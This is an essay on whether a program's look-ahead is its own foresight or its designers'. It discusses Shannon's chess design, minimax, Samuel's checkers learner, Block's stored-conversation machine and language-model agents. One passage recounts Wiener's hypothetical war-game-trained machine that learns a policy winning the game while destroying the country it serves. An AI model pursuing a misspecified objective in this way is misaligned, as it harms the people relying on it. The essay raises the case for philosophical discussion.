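# Whether Artificial Intelligence Has Foresight of Its Own or Borrows Its Programmers'

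## What foresight is and how a program looks ahead

Some computer programs work out what could happen next and use the result to choose their actions. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this foresight belongs to the program or to its designers.

In the standard example, a chess program sacrifices a knight and delivers checkmate ten moves later. Its programmer never saw the position and may be too weak a player to have found the sacrifice. The program found it, but only by running instructions the programmer wrote, which raises the question of whether the program or the programmer foresaw the win.

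The question is older than working chess programs. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a general-purpose computer could play the game. He predicted that it would readily sacrifice a queen for a later checkmate if the whole combination was within its computing limits. The first full working program followed in 1958, according to *Computer Chess and Search*, which traces most early programs back to Shannon's paper.

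A game from 1977 shows that a program's moves alone may not reveal whether it looked ahead. At the World Computer Chess Championship in Toronto, an American program named Duchess gave check to the defending champion, the Soviet program Kaissa. Kaissa could have moved its king aside, but it blocked the check with a rook instead. Duchess captured the rook without losing anything in return, and Kaissa went on to lose. Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) attributed the loss to a bug that the Soviet team had missed after reprogramming Kaissa a few weeks earlier. But the moves, reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *WCCC 1977*, show that if the king had moved aside, Duchess could have sacrificed its queen at once and forced checkmate four moves later. A search deep enough to find that checkmate would choose the rook move, but a bug could occasionally produce the same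 move.

### What counts as foresight

Foresight means representing a possible future state and using that representation to choose what to do now. A tide table predicts high water, but the foresight belongs to the captain who uses it to decide to delay sailing. A thermostat acts, but only on the current temperature, and it has no representation of how warm the room will be in an hour. Rovatsos, in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, calls the thermostat completely autonomous, apart from the user's choice of temperature, and hardly intelligent, so running without supervision is not foresight. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) makes a similar distinction between an amoeba, which merely follows the source it reacts to, and a cat, which runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

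The biologist Robert Rosen (1985) linked prediction and action in a similar way in *Anticipatory Systems*. He wrote that organisms maintain internal predictive models of themselves and their surroundings, and use the predictions "for purpose of control in the present". Psychologists often use the word "foresight" in a richer sense. *Foresight beyond the very next event*, a study of four-year-olds, treats it as a kind of mental time travel, in which a person projects herself into a future episode. Few people would say that a chess program does that. But requiring self-projection would settle the dispute over AI foresight by definition, while the less demanding sense leaves it open.

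The definition depends on how a choice is made, so good results alone don't satisfy it. Shannon imagined a "dictionary" that lists every possible chess position, roughly 10^43 of them, with the correct move beside each. A machine that used it would play magnificent sacrifices without looking ahead, because it would only find the current position in the list and make the move printed there. Whoever or whatever filled in the dictionary would have exercised any foresight behind those moves.

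No one could build the chess dictionary, but the game of Nim allows something close to it. Players take matches from several piles, and they can work out who is winning with a little arithmetic. They write the size of each pile in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3, for example, give 01, 10 and 11, which put two ones in each column. Shannon reports that Westinghouse built a machine that plays Nim perfectly. Such a machine only needs to look one move ahead for a move that leaves the opponent in a losing position, because a mathematician's rule covers the rest of the game.

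Actual programs can mix the two ways of playing. Shannon suggested storing a few hundred standard openings, so that the machine would play its first moves from memory, as masters do, and start calculating once the opponent departed from the stored openings.

### Look-ahead search in a two-move example

Look-ahead search means trying out sequences of future actions before taking one. A program needs a world model to do this, which is whatever lets it work out what would follow from an action. In chess, the rules serve as the world model because they determine which moves are legal and how each one changes the board.

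Suppose the program has two possible moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program plays out each combination on a copy of the board in memory and scores the four resulting positions. Positive scores favour the program.

| Program's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other reply | What the move is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | −4 | −4 |
| B | +2 | +1 | +1 |

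The opponent will answer A with the reply that leads to −4, and B with the reply that leads to +1. Those scores become the values of the two moves, so the program plays B. A could lead to the best outcome of all, but only if the opponent chose a different reply.

Game theorists call the procedure minimax. Writing $f(m, r)$ for the score after the program's move $m$ and the opponent's reply $r$, the program looks for

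$$\max_{m}\ \min_{r}\ f(m, r).$$

In Shannon's example, the machine has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each, which gives nine final positions. If the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the machine, the three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so the machine plays the move worth +1. To look further ahead, the program starts from the last positions and works backwards, taking the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the highest on its own, until it reaches the move it has to make now.

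The scores come from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon's rough version gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. The king counts 200, more than everything else together, so that no gain in material can make up for checkmate.

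Every practical chess program stops somewhere and relies on such estimates because it cannot follow every line to the end of the game. By Shannon's calculation, a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives around a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

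If a program's search ends just after White captures a queen, White appears to be nine points ahead, even when Black will recapture on the next move. To avoid this error, Shannon proposed continuing the search until no exchange is in progress and concentrating on forceful moves such as checks and captures. Early programmers favoured selective searches of this kind. Exhaustive searches overtook them in the 1970s as computers grew faster, and most programs are now closer to the exhaustive type, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Both kinds of search have a limit, and if the benefit of a sacrifice comes one move beyond it, the program counts the sacrifice as a loss of material.

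### Four parts, and who supplied each

The example contains a goal, a world model, a method of search and a plan. Distinguishing them is useful because each can come from a different source. The nine subprograms (T0 to T8) and the master program (T9) in Shannon's design fit into these four categories.

| Part | In the two-move example | In Shannon's design | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A high score, standing in for checkmate | T8 scores a position | Programmer |
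| World model | The legal moves and their effects on the board | T0 to T7 make moves and list the legal ones | Programmer |
| Method of search | Take the move whose worst reply does least harm | T9 maximises and minimises | Programmer |
| Plan | Play B, expecting +1 | The result of running the rest | Program, during play |

The world model by itself produces no foresight. With T0 to T7 alone, a machine can play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and usually won by checkmate within four or five moves.

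The first row of the table is not clear-cut. Checkmate is the goal of chess, but the rule that doubled pawns are weak comes from experience of which positions tend to win. Shannon's T8 combines the two, so the programmer has supplied both the goal and a good deal of advice about how to reach it. The treatment of the opponent is also hard to classify. Shannon built it into the search, but "the opponent will find the worst reply" is a claim about how part of the world behaves. If the programmer replaces it with "the opponent picks replies at random", A is worth the average of +9 and −4, which is 2.5, and B is worth 1.5, so the program now plays A even though the board and the scores are the same.

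Nobody typed in the plan to play B, but B follows by arithmetic from things that somebody did type in. Shannon wrote that the designer can calculate the move the machine will choose in any position, and so "in a sense can play an equally good game". In practice the calculation would take far too long, and the machine might well play better than its designer if both had the same time to think. By 1977, the best programs could beat their own programmers in complicated tactical positions, Sports Illustrated reported, though they were still no match for masters.

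Automated planners use the same design outside games. In STRIPS, the classic scheme, the designer describes each action by its preconditions and effects. Driving from Edinburgh to Glasgow, for example, requires the car and the driver to be in Edinburgh, and it puts both in Glasgow. Given a goal, such as having the driver in London, the planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it. Rovatsos points out that this description of driving doesn't require the car to be in working order, ignores the chance of lightning on the way, and leaves the fuel level unchanged. No plan will allow for any of these, and he concludes that the planner will be "no less and no more provident" than the human who gave it its theory of cause and effect.

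This claim seems right about the world model, at least for planners that can't correct a faulty one, but it needs more care when applied to plans. A chess programmer supplies the rules without error and still can't see most of what follows from them. Rovatsos himself says that people often build these systems because the range of solutions is too large for a person to reason through.

### When nobody writes the world model

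Shannon thought the chief weakness of his machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes; its play could improve only if someone improved the program. He sketched a remedy, which he considered impractical at the time, in which a higher-level program would change the numbers in the evaluation function according to the results of games.

Training a neural network takes that idea much further. A network turns an input into an output by repeated arithmetic with a great many numbers, called weights. In supervised learning, the data pair each input with the output the designers want. A training algorithm measures how far the network's output falls from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. In reinforcement learning, no one supplies the right answer. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, perhaps only at the end of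 a long episode. The algorithm then adjusts the system to collect more reward.

The designers of a trained system still pick the data, define the reward, write the training algorithm and decide when to stop training, but they don't write the procedure the finished network uses to get from input to output. If the network contains a world model, that model and any method for using it are spread across the weights. Rovatsos describes the link between the designer's view of the world and the system's as looser here than in planning. The designer cannot say in advance what the algorithm will produce, and may find the resulting weights very hard to read.

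Being trained does not give a system foresight, however. Rovatsos borrows a textbook example in which an agent crosses a grid and sometimes veers off course. One square gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1. A standard method, Q-learning, estimates how good each action is in each square, and updates those estimates backward from the squares near the reward to squares further away. After enough trials, the agent takes a long detour instead of a short path beside the bad square. To choose a move, it only has to compare the stored estimates for its current square. It need not represent any later square, even though the detour looks like foresight. Through training, the estimates already take later rewards into account, much as the binary rule takes the rest of a game of Nim into account. Larger networks may do something closer to search among their own weights, but that has to be tested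 by experiment.

AlphaGo, the program that brought computers to the level of the best human players of the board game Go, had a world model that was partly written by its designers and partly learned in training. The designers trained it to predict human moves using 30 million positions from expert games, then had it play millions of games against itself. During a game, it estimated the quality of positions several moves ahead and chose its move accordingly. The designers supplied the goal, the rules and the randomised search, while the program's predictions of an opponent's likely moves and its estimates of which positions were promising came from training.

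### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then train it further with human judgements of its answers and with rewards for completing tasks, such as making a faulty computer program pass its tests. Like the tide table, a bare prediction of the next token concerns what comes next, and no choice of action has to depend on it.

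A language model becomes an agent when people run it in a loop. Software around the model, called a harness, sends it a request and a list of actions it may take, such as searching the web, opening a file or running a command. The model produces text that names an action. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, for a handful of steps or for thousands. Because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the harness may also keep notes and feed them back during long tasks.

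Suppose a user asks such an agent to repair an online shop that rejects some orders. The model requests the error log, and the harness returns it. The log suggests that the cause is a change in how the shop records dates. The model then writes that correcting the format now would make last month's orders unreadable, and it requests a command to convert the old records before it changes anything else. Taken at face value, this fits the definition of foresight, because the text describes a future state, unreadable orders, and the next action avoids it. Anyone can read minimax's procedure, but it is harder to establish whether this model's written reasoning guides its actions or only accompanies them.

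Rovatsos describes an agent as a piece of software or hardware that operates persistently in an environment on its designer's behalf, perceiving and acting. No designer can foresee everything such an agent will meet, so the practical course is to plan over a limited horizon, act, check what happened and plan again. This loop is older than language models, but when a language model runs it, the parts come from many sources. The user states the goal in ordinary words, and the developers' training and standing instructions affect how the model interprets them. The world model derives from what millions of people wrote, most of them without the task in mind. Nobody designed the method of search, if the model has one, apart from whatever routine the harness imposes. The plan appears only while the agent runs. "The designer" of such a system therefore covers whoever wrote, trained or set it up,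 and these may be different people who have never met.

### Three views of whose foresight it is

One view is that the foresight is the programmer's, because a program only carries out what its makers put into it, whether they wrote the instructions by hand or arranged the training. A second view is that the foresight belongs to whatever system does the predicting, no matter who built it. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly held that a target-seeking torpedo is intrinsically purposeful and a clock is not, although engineers design both for a purpose. A third view is that only beings with needs can have foresight, because a future can matter only to something that stands to gain or lose by it.

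People on all sides could accept the above account of the chess program, including who supplied the rules and who worked out move B, but they disagree about what follows from it. Those who credit the programmer with foresight point out that the goal, the rules and the method all came from outside the program, but they have to explain how a designer can foresee a move that she could never have found. Those who credit the system point out that the predicting takes place in the program, and they have to say whether it matters that someone else chose the goal. Those who think foresight requires needs object that the program ranks +1 above −4 even though neither result is any better or worse for the program. Trained systems intensify all of these disagreements because their designers supply less by hand and it is much harder to find out what the system is doing when it chooses.

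## The view that the foresight is the programmer's

Ada Lovelace stated the central idea of this view in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". By anticipating she meant reaching a mathematical truth before any person has, which is not quite foresight. Her reasoning still applies to foresight, since a machine that works only from orders can do only what somebody already knew how to order.

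Halpern, in *No Ghost in the Machine*, defends her and finds two claims in the passage. The first is that a computer can do only what people know how to instruct it to do, and the second is that it can do all of what they know how to instruct it to do. He thinks the second claim explains why computers keep doing things that look like thinking, because people keep finding new algorithms and the computer executes each one quickly and without error. He compares locating the thinking in the computer to expecting an orchestra inside a CD player, since he regards an algorithm as human thought in preserved form.

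The Nim machine strongly supports this view. The mathematician who proved the binary rule never looked at most of the positions the machine would meet, but his proof covers all of them. So even if a programmer never saw a particular chess position, the foresight could still be hers.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, extended the view to intentions. In *Science* in September 1960, he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in rare malfunctions (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. For example, a chess program might spend six moves trapping a bishop. Nobody told it to trap that bishop, but doing so raises a score that the programmer wrote as a stand-in for winning.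 On Samuel's account, the plan is therefore indirectly the programmer's.

Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. Many philosophers believe neither, holding that a person's choices can have mechanical causes and still be her own. If they are right, we can't tell whose intentions a machine acts on just from the fact that it follows rules.

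The view is still current. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that AI systems receive their "intentions" from outside and so have no meaningful agency. He holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question, but only because its developers built in random parameters, so he counts the variation as their decision. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers adjust it, as people do with tools. He adds that "autonomous" originally meant only that a machine had some flexibility about means, and that someone else still has to set its goals and rules. The philosopher Hans Jonas drew a related distinction between serving a purpose and having one.

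Some of Rehak's reasons are better than others. Determinism doesn't rule out foresight, since the two-move chess program is completely deterministic and still plays B because of what it predicts. He also says that intention and internal representation are absent when digital systems behave in unplanned ways, as in the high-frequency trading crashes of 2012. As a general claim about programs this is wrong, since a chess program keeps a copy of the board and changes it to compute what would follow. His point about goals is much harder to dismiss, because a chess program's aim of checkmate did come from outside, and nobody in the dispute denies it.

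### The program that beat its author

Samuel was answering the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who co-wrote the 1943 paper on purposeful behaviour. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener attacked the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He conceded that people can probably understand every element of a machine's behaviour sooner or later, but he worried that they might do so long after the machine had finished, too late to act, like a driver who reacts too slowly and hits the wall.

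Wiener's evidence came from checkers. After 10 to 20 hours, programs that learned from their games could beat their programmers, often with unforeseen tactics. Wiener granted that such a program could use only a fixed list of factors, but he still saw originality in its tactics and in the weight it came to give each factor.

The awkward thing for Samuel is that he had written IBM's learning checkers program himself. He described it in 1959. As Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explains, the program looked ahead and applied minimax much as Shannon had proposed for chess, and it scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum:

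$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}.$$

Each $x$ measured a feature of the position, such as mobility, and each $w$ determined how much that feature counted. Samuel supplied 38 features. The program used 16 at a time and kept the rest in reserve. It calculated the advantage in pieces, the most important feature, separately.

The program learned by comparing the score it had given a position when it last moved with the score its look-ahead produced a move later. The later score was more reliable because it took in more of the game. If the first score was +4 and the second +10, the first had been too low, so features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight and features that had counted against it deserved less. Because a single comparison could mislead, the program set the weights from a running record of how often each feature had agreed with the direction of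 the correction. It moved any feature with a persistently poor record to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with another.

Much of this happened while the program played itself. One version, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while another, Beta, kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. In the first series of 28 games, all 16 features began with equal weight, and the program played extremely poorly at first. At least 20 different features ranked first at some point. By the end, observers described the program as a better-than-average player, and Samuel concluded that a program could learn to outplay its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

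Samuel had put in the rules, the look-ahead, the learning procedure and the direction of play. The program always treated having more pieces than its opponent as good. Samuel noted that with the sign reversed, it would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose. Learning consisted of making early scores agree with later ones, so without this fixed feature the program could have achieved perfect agreement, and learned nothing about checkers, by scoring every position on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Experience could change almost everything about how the program played, but Samuel had to supply its goal, which is good evidence for his side of the argument about goals.

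Samuel had not put in the weights, because he didn't know their correct signs or sizes. He also wrote that he had been unable to define some concepts that experts seemed to use, and that he had found some useful features more or less by accident. His own experiment therefore refutes theView "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" if it means that he already knew whatever the program came to use. The statement is true if it means that the weights followed from his instructions and the games played, but that is the case for every program that runs correctly, and it leaves open who foresaw what.

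Samuel's checkers program was weaker than its reputation. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which draws on Jonathan Schaeffer's history of computer checkers, describes its celebrated 1962 win over Robert Nealey, whom IBM had presented as one of the country's foremost players. Nealey had not won a state championship at the time, and he lost a drawn position through an elementary mistake. He won the rematch, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world title. None of this supports the claim that the program's skill was Samuel's, because he was not a better player than the program.

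In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified", pointing out that in 1952 Wiener had denied machines "an independent will and purpose" and had located the danger in human stupidity. But one of Wiener's examples from 1960 is difficult for the idea of subsidiary intentions. Wiener imagined a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons and trains on war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country really wants, the machine may learn a policy that wins the game but destroys the country. Samuel could say that the machine derived this policy from the programmer's intention by following her rules. But the programmer would never have run the program if she had foreseen the policy, so the foresight cannot have been hers, though she may well deserve the blame.

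### What surprise shows

Alan Turing gave the best-known reply to Lovelace in his 1950 essay *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He said that machines often surprised him, largely because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought people underrate such surprises because they assume that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

Halpern considers surprise worthless as evidence. An audience is surprised when a magician makes an elephant disappear as promised, and perhaps more surprised if the curtain opens and the elephant is still there. Surprise depends on what the onlookers expected, so he is right that it can't establish foresight in a machine. A pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers and display a product that its designer could not have guessed, without looking ahead at all. Kaissa's rook move in 1977 would have startled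 its team whether it came from a bug or from a deep search.

But a programmer who is astonished by a program's sacrifice did not represent the position in which it pays off, so the program cannot have borrowed that foresight from the programmer. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, gave the usual answer, that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program that people feed into it. This is true, but the theorems of geometry are also logical consequences of Euclid's postulates, and nobody credits Euclid with the ones that later mathematicians proved.

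The designer foresees a move only if she works it out before the program plays it. A defender of this view might cite Shannon's point that she could, in principle, calculate every move herself, but a calculation she finished after the game would only explain the moves.

A better defence goes back to Nim. The chess programmer doesn't know which move the program will choose, but she knows that if there is a forced checkmate within the range of a complete search, the program will find it. So before the game begins, she foresees that it will win such positions, though not how. But her foresight has a different object from the program's. She predicts that the program will find some winning line, while the program has to find the line and choose a move because of it.

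Programmers often set out to supply general methods and leave the program to work out the steps. Minsky's *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) contrasts early programs, whose programmers had to imagine every step, with the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s. They gave it rules of the form "if what you have differs from what you want in this way, try that method", and the program applied a rule whenever it was needed. Minsky says such programs solved problems in ways their programmers could not anticipate, because the programmers only had to say what sorts of things were worth trying.

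Turing's other reply was that a machine might learn. He suggested building something like a child's mind and educating it, and he expected that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside. Learning weakens even the general kind of foresight. Samuel had good reason to hope that his program would become a stronger player, but without an equivalent of the Nim proof he could not promise it. He called its learning erratic in the first series, and after 28 games of the second it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

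### Block's machine

The clearest case of borrowed intelligence is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He meant it to have no intelligence at all and yet meet a definition that counts a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. That definition descends from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

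Block begins with every sequence of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of sequences is finite. A very large team of programmers picks out the sequences that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might give them all the personality of Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on for the hour.

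Block also gives a tidier version, a tree. The programmers write one reply to each sentence the judge might start with. Under each reply they list everything the judge might say next, and write one reply to each of those. With ten possible remarks at each turn, three turns would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies. A real conversation would need far more. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test uses about a hundred of them, which makes $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree avoids much of the repetition, but it would still need about $10^{750}$ replies if the judge typed half of the hundred sentences.

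This does not trouble him, because he is attacking a definition, and a definition fails if something could conceivably satisfy it without being intelligent. He says the machine, which would discuss anything sensibly, has "the intelligence of a toaster", and he concludes, "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers."

Block compares the machine to a two-way radio. A radio with a clever person at the other end also produces sensible replies, and nobody credits the radio for them. That person doesn't need to foresee the questions, because they hear each one before answering it. But Block's programmers never hear the judge and can influence the conversation only through what they stored beforehand, so they have to imagine possible conversations and decide in advance what to say in each. The machine is therefore also a pure case of borrowed foresight, since the programmers did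 all the looking ahead.

In another of Block's examples, a man named Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's move onto the other board, so the two grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones, who found the trick in a comic book, seems to be a genius until someone notices. His moves only echo the grandmasters' moves, and Block thinks the ordinary concept of intelligence excludes such echoes.

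### Why Block does not side with Samuel

Block denies that his argument applies to every intelligent machine, though up to this point it might seem to be the best argument for the programmer's side. The first objection he considers is that it proves too much, since one could say of any intelligent machine that its intelligence belongs to its programmers. He replies that if people ever build an intelligent machine, they will presumably do it by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, perhaps based on general principles that researchers have yet to discover. People will have made the machine intelligent, but the intelligence will be its own, "just as our intelligence is no less ours" if it came mainly from our parents' skilful efforts.

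He contrasts two machines that make clever puns. If the stored-conversation machine makes one, a programmer thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation and wrote it down, so colleagues could say "Jones thought of that pun" and be literally correct. They could not say this of a pun by a machine that had worked out for itself what would be funny. A machine's output merely repeats its maker's thinking only if the maker came up with that output. Samuel's claim about subsidiary intentions ignores this difference between a plan that somebody devised and a plan that follows from rules somebody wrote.

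In a footnote, Block moves further from Samuel by considering a machine whose stored conversations came into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers. He says this machine would be just as unintelligent as the programmed one, because its processing would be just as elementary. The programmed machine's lack of intelligence therefore doesn't depend on someone else having supplied the intelligence. Similarly, a table of perfect chess moves that arose by accident would involve no foresight on anyone's part.

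Block thinks that his machine lacks some "richness" of information processing, perhaps connected with abstract principles of problem solving, but he says he wishes he could explain what that richness is. He also sketches a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in her body. Nobody stored this computer's replies in advance, but Block doesn't take that as a guarantee of intelligence. He suspects that it isn't intelligent either, though he admits that his argument there is incomplete.

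Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, pressed Block to consider a revised definition that requires a system to reply sensibly while avoiding the explosive growth of possibilities that makes the stored-conversation machine so large. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it makes the internal workings matter. He also found the condition ambiguous. Human beings may fail if a system has to avoid the explosion entirely, but a compressed version of his machine might pass if a system only has to postpone it for long enough. Chess programs postpone it by stopping the search and estimating how good the resulting positions are.

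Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent but rejects his conclusion. He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is what makes it unintelligent, and that the example, properly understood, supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. A behavioural difference might appear in what the machine cannot discuss, since a collection completed last year contains nothing about this morning's news. Block answers that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for decades. That doesn't obviously help if the judge spends ten minutes telling Crusoe the news and then asks what he makes of it. Block would reply that the right collection contains that conversation too. In principle it does, so the disagreement is partly about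 how much weight to give a machine that could never exist.

The criticism has less force when applied to foresight, because foresight depends on how a choice comes about, as Shannon's dictionary of positions illustrates. Ben-Yami's point is still useful in practice, because any table that people could build will have gaps, and probing for them is one way to find out what kind of machine one is dealing with.

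### Had someone already thought of it?

Block's remark about the pun suggests a test for outputs beyond conversation, which is whether someone had already thought of the output for that situation and the system got it from them. The test has to include the situation because somebody has played every individual chess move before, just as somebody has used every word in a new pun. The credit goes to whoever saw that the move or word fitted the situation.

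| Case | Had someone already thought of it? | Does the system look ahead when it chooses? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess opening book | Yes, human players | No |
| Computed endgame table | Usually not; a program worked it out earlier | No |
| Search program in a new position | No | Yes |
| Language model reciting a poem | Yes, the poet | It has no need to |
| Language model composing a new answer | Not as a whole | Unclear |

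A chess program's opening book, a store of standard openings like the one Shannon suggested, is a small version of Block's machine. The search program is different because it can find a sacrifice in a position that has never arisen before, and no colleague can then say that one of the programmers thought of the move.

An endgame table looks like an opening book but is made differently. A computer starts from every possible checkmate with a few pieces on the board and works backwards, recording the best move in each position that leads there. A program that later consults the table doesn't look ahead. The programmers didn't look ahead either, and some of the winning sequences are so long and strange that no human player had found them. The foresight lies in the earlier computation, so if the playing program borrows foresight, it borrows it from the program that built the table.

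An earlier version of Samuel's checkers program stored about 53,000 positions together with the scores that its look-ahead had given them. When a three-move search ended on a stored position, the program used the stored score, which already reflected a search three moves further on. Samuel called this rote learning, and it made the program good at openings and at recognising won and lost endings. Like Block's machine, the program retrieved answers, but it had largely calculated them itself. Retrieving those answers was like remembering a conclusion one reached last week, which isn't borrowing from someone else.

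The Nealey game shows why the test has to take into account where the output came from. Nealey reported that nearly all the play up to his losing move had appeared in print before, so someone had already thought of those moves. Everything afterwards was original as far as he could discover. Samuel had made a point in 1959 of not giving his program standard openings, but the rote-learning version had followed many published games and had learned to imitate masters in the opening. The fact that the early moves were in print doesn't show whether the program in 1962 retrieved them from memory or calculated them afresh.

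Language models raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. A model that recites a famous poem is clearly an echo, but it echoes the poet. The engineers who trained the model may never have read the poem, so the credit doesn't go to them. Rehak treats everything such a model writes as a statistical recombination of its input texts. That may accurately describe how the model produces its output, but it cannot show that someone had already thought of the result, since Jones's pun also recombined words he had learned from other people.

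The agent in the earlier example warned against correcting a shop's date format before converting the old orders. Many programmers have written about that kind of mistake, though none had this shop in mind. If the model recognised a familiar type of problem and attached the familiar warning, it relied on their general foresight, much as the Nim machine relies on a proof. If it worked out from the shop's records which orders would become unreadable, it predicted something that none of them had. Searching the training data for the warning wouldn't show which happened, because someone may have made the same point in other words, and a match wouldn't prove copying. The model could print the same sentence in both cases, so the evidence has to come from how it behaves when the details change and from what happens inside it.

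## The view that the foresight belongs to the system that does the predicting

On the second view, foresight is something a system does, so it belongs to whatever represents a possible future and acts on it. Similarly, a pump is what moves the water, even though an engineer built it. Builders get credit only for their own foresight, such as when Block's programmers imagined each conversation in advance.

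An early version of this view came from work on anti-aircraft gunnery during the Second World War. Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second covers a kilometre during a ten-second shell flight, so the gun has to aim ahead of it. The project was not a success, but as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. He and Bigelow extended the idea to animals and people in their 1943 paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

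### From the clock to the thrown stone

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour by a thing's inputs and outputs and deliberately ignore its internal structure. They define behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, then narrow this broad category in steps.

Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone's flight is passive because all its energy came from the thrower.

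"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time or ..." with another object or event. A torpedo that steers towards a ship meets this definition, since hitting the ship is such a condition. A clock doesn't, because its hands go round without heading for any final position, even though clockmakers have a purpose in making it. A gun doesn't either, because people can fire it at random just as easily as at a target.

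This is why they call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" and say the clock is not. "Intrinsic" here describes how the torpedo works, not who chose the ship. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces a different use of the word back to Aristotle and Kant, for whom an artefact's purpose is extrinsic because it comes from a maker or user. In that sense, the torpedo's purpose is as extrinsic as the clock's. People who argue over whether a machine's purpose is "its own" can therefore be answering different questions, one about how the machine steers and the other about where its target came from.

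In negative feedback, the remaining error controls the behaviour, so a torpedo pointing to the left of its target ship turns right. A snake striking at a frog has a goal but no feedback during the strike, which is too fast for it to correct by sight. A machine that overcorrects swings further each time and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water, until the water spills.

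Simple feedback needs no prediction. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes a water clock from the third century BC whose inventor, Ktesibios, kept the flow steady with a regulator much like the float valve in a toilet tank. Such a valve responds only to the present water level. Likewise, a bloodhound follows a scent from place to place without working out where its quarry will be. A cat chasing a mouse does aim ahead, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call this first-order prediction because the cat has to anticipate only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction because the thrower has to anticipate the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow requires a still higher order. The researchers suspect that rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that humans may be capable of quite high orders.

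Because the scheme ignores internal structure, it can't distinguish the cat from a machine that reads its turns from a table, as a player could read chess moves from Shannon's dictionary. Rosenblueth and colleagues grant that a machine needs a suitable internal organisation to predict the path of a moving light, but they don't say what would make it suitable.

### Taylor's objections and the pursuing car

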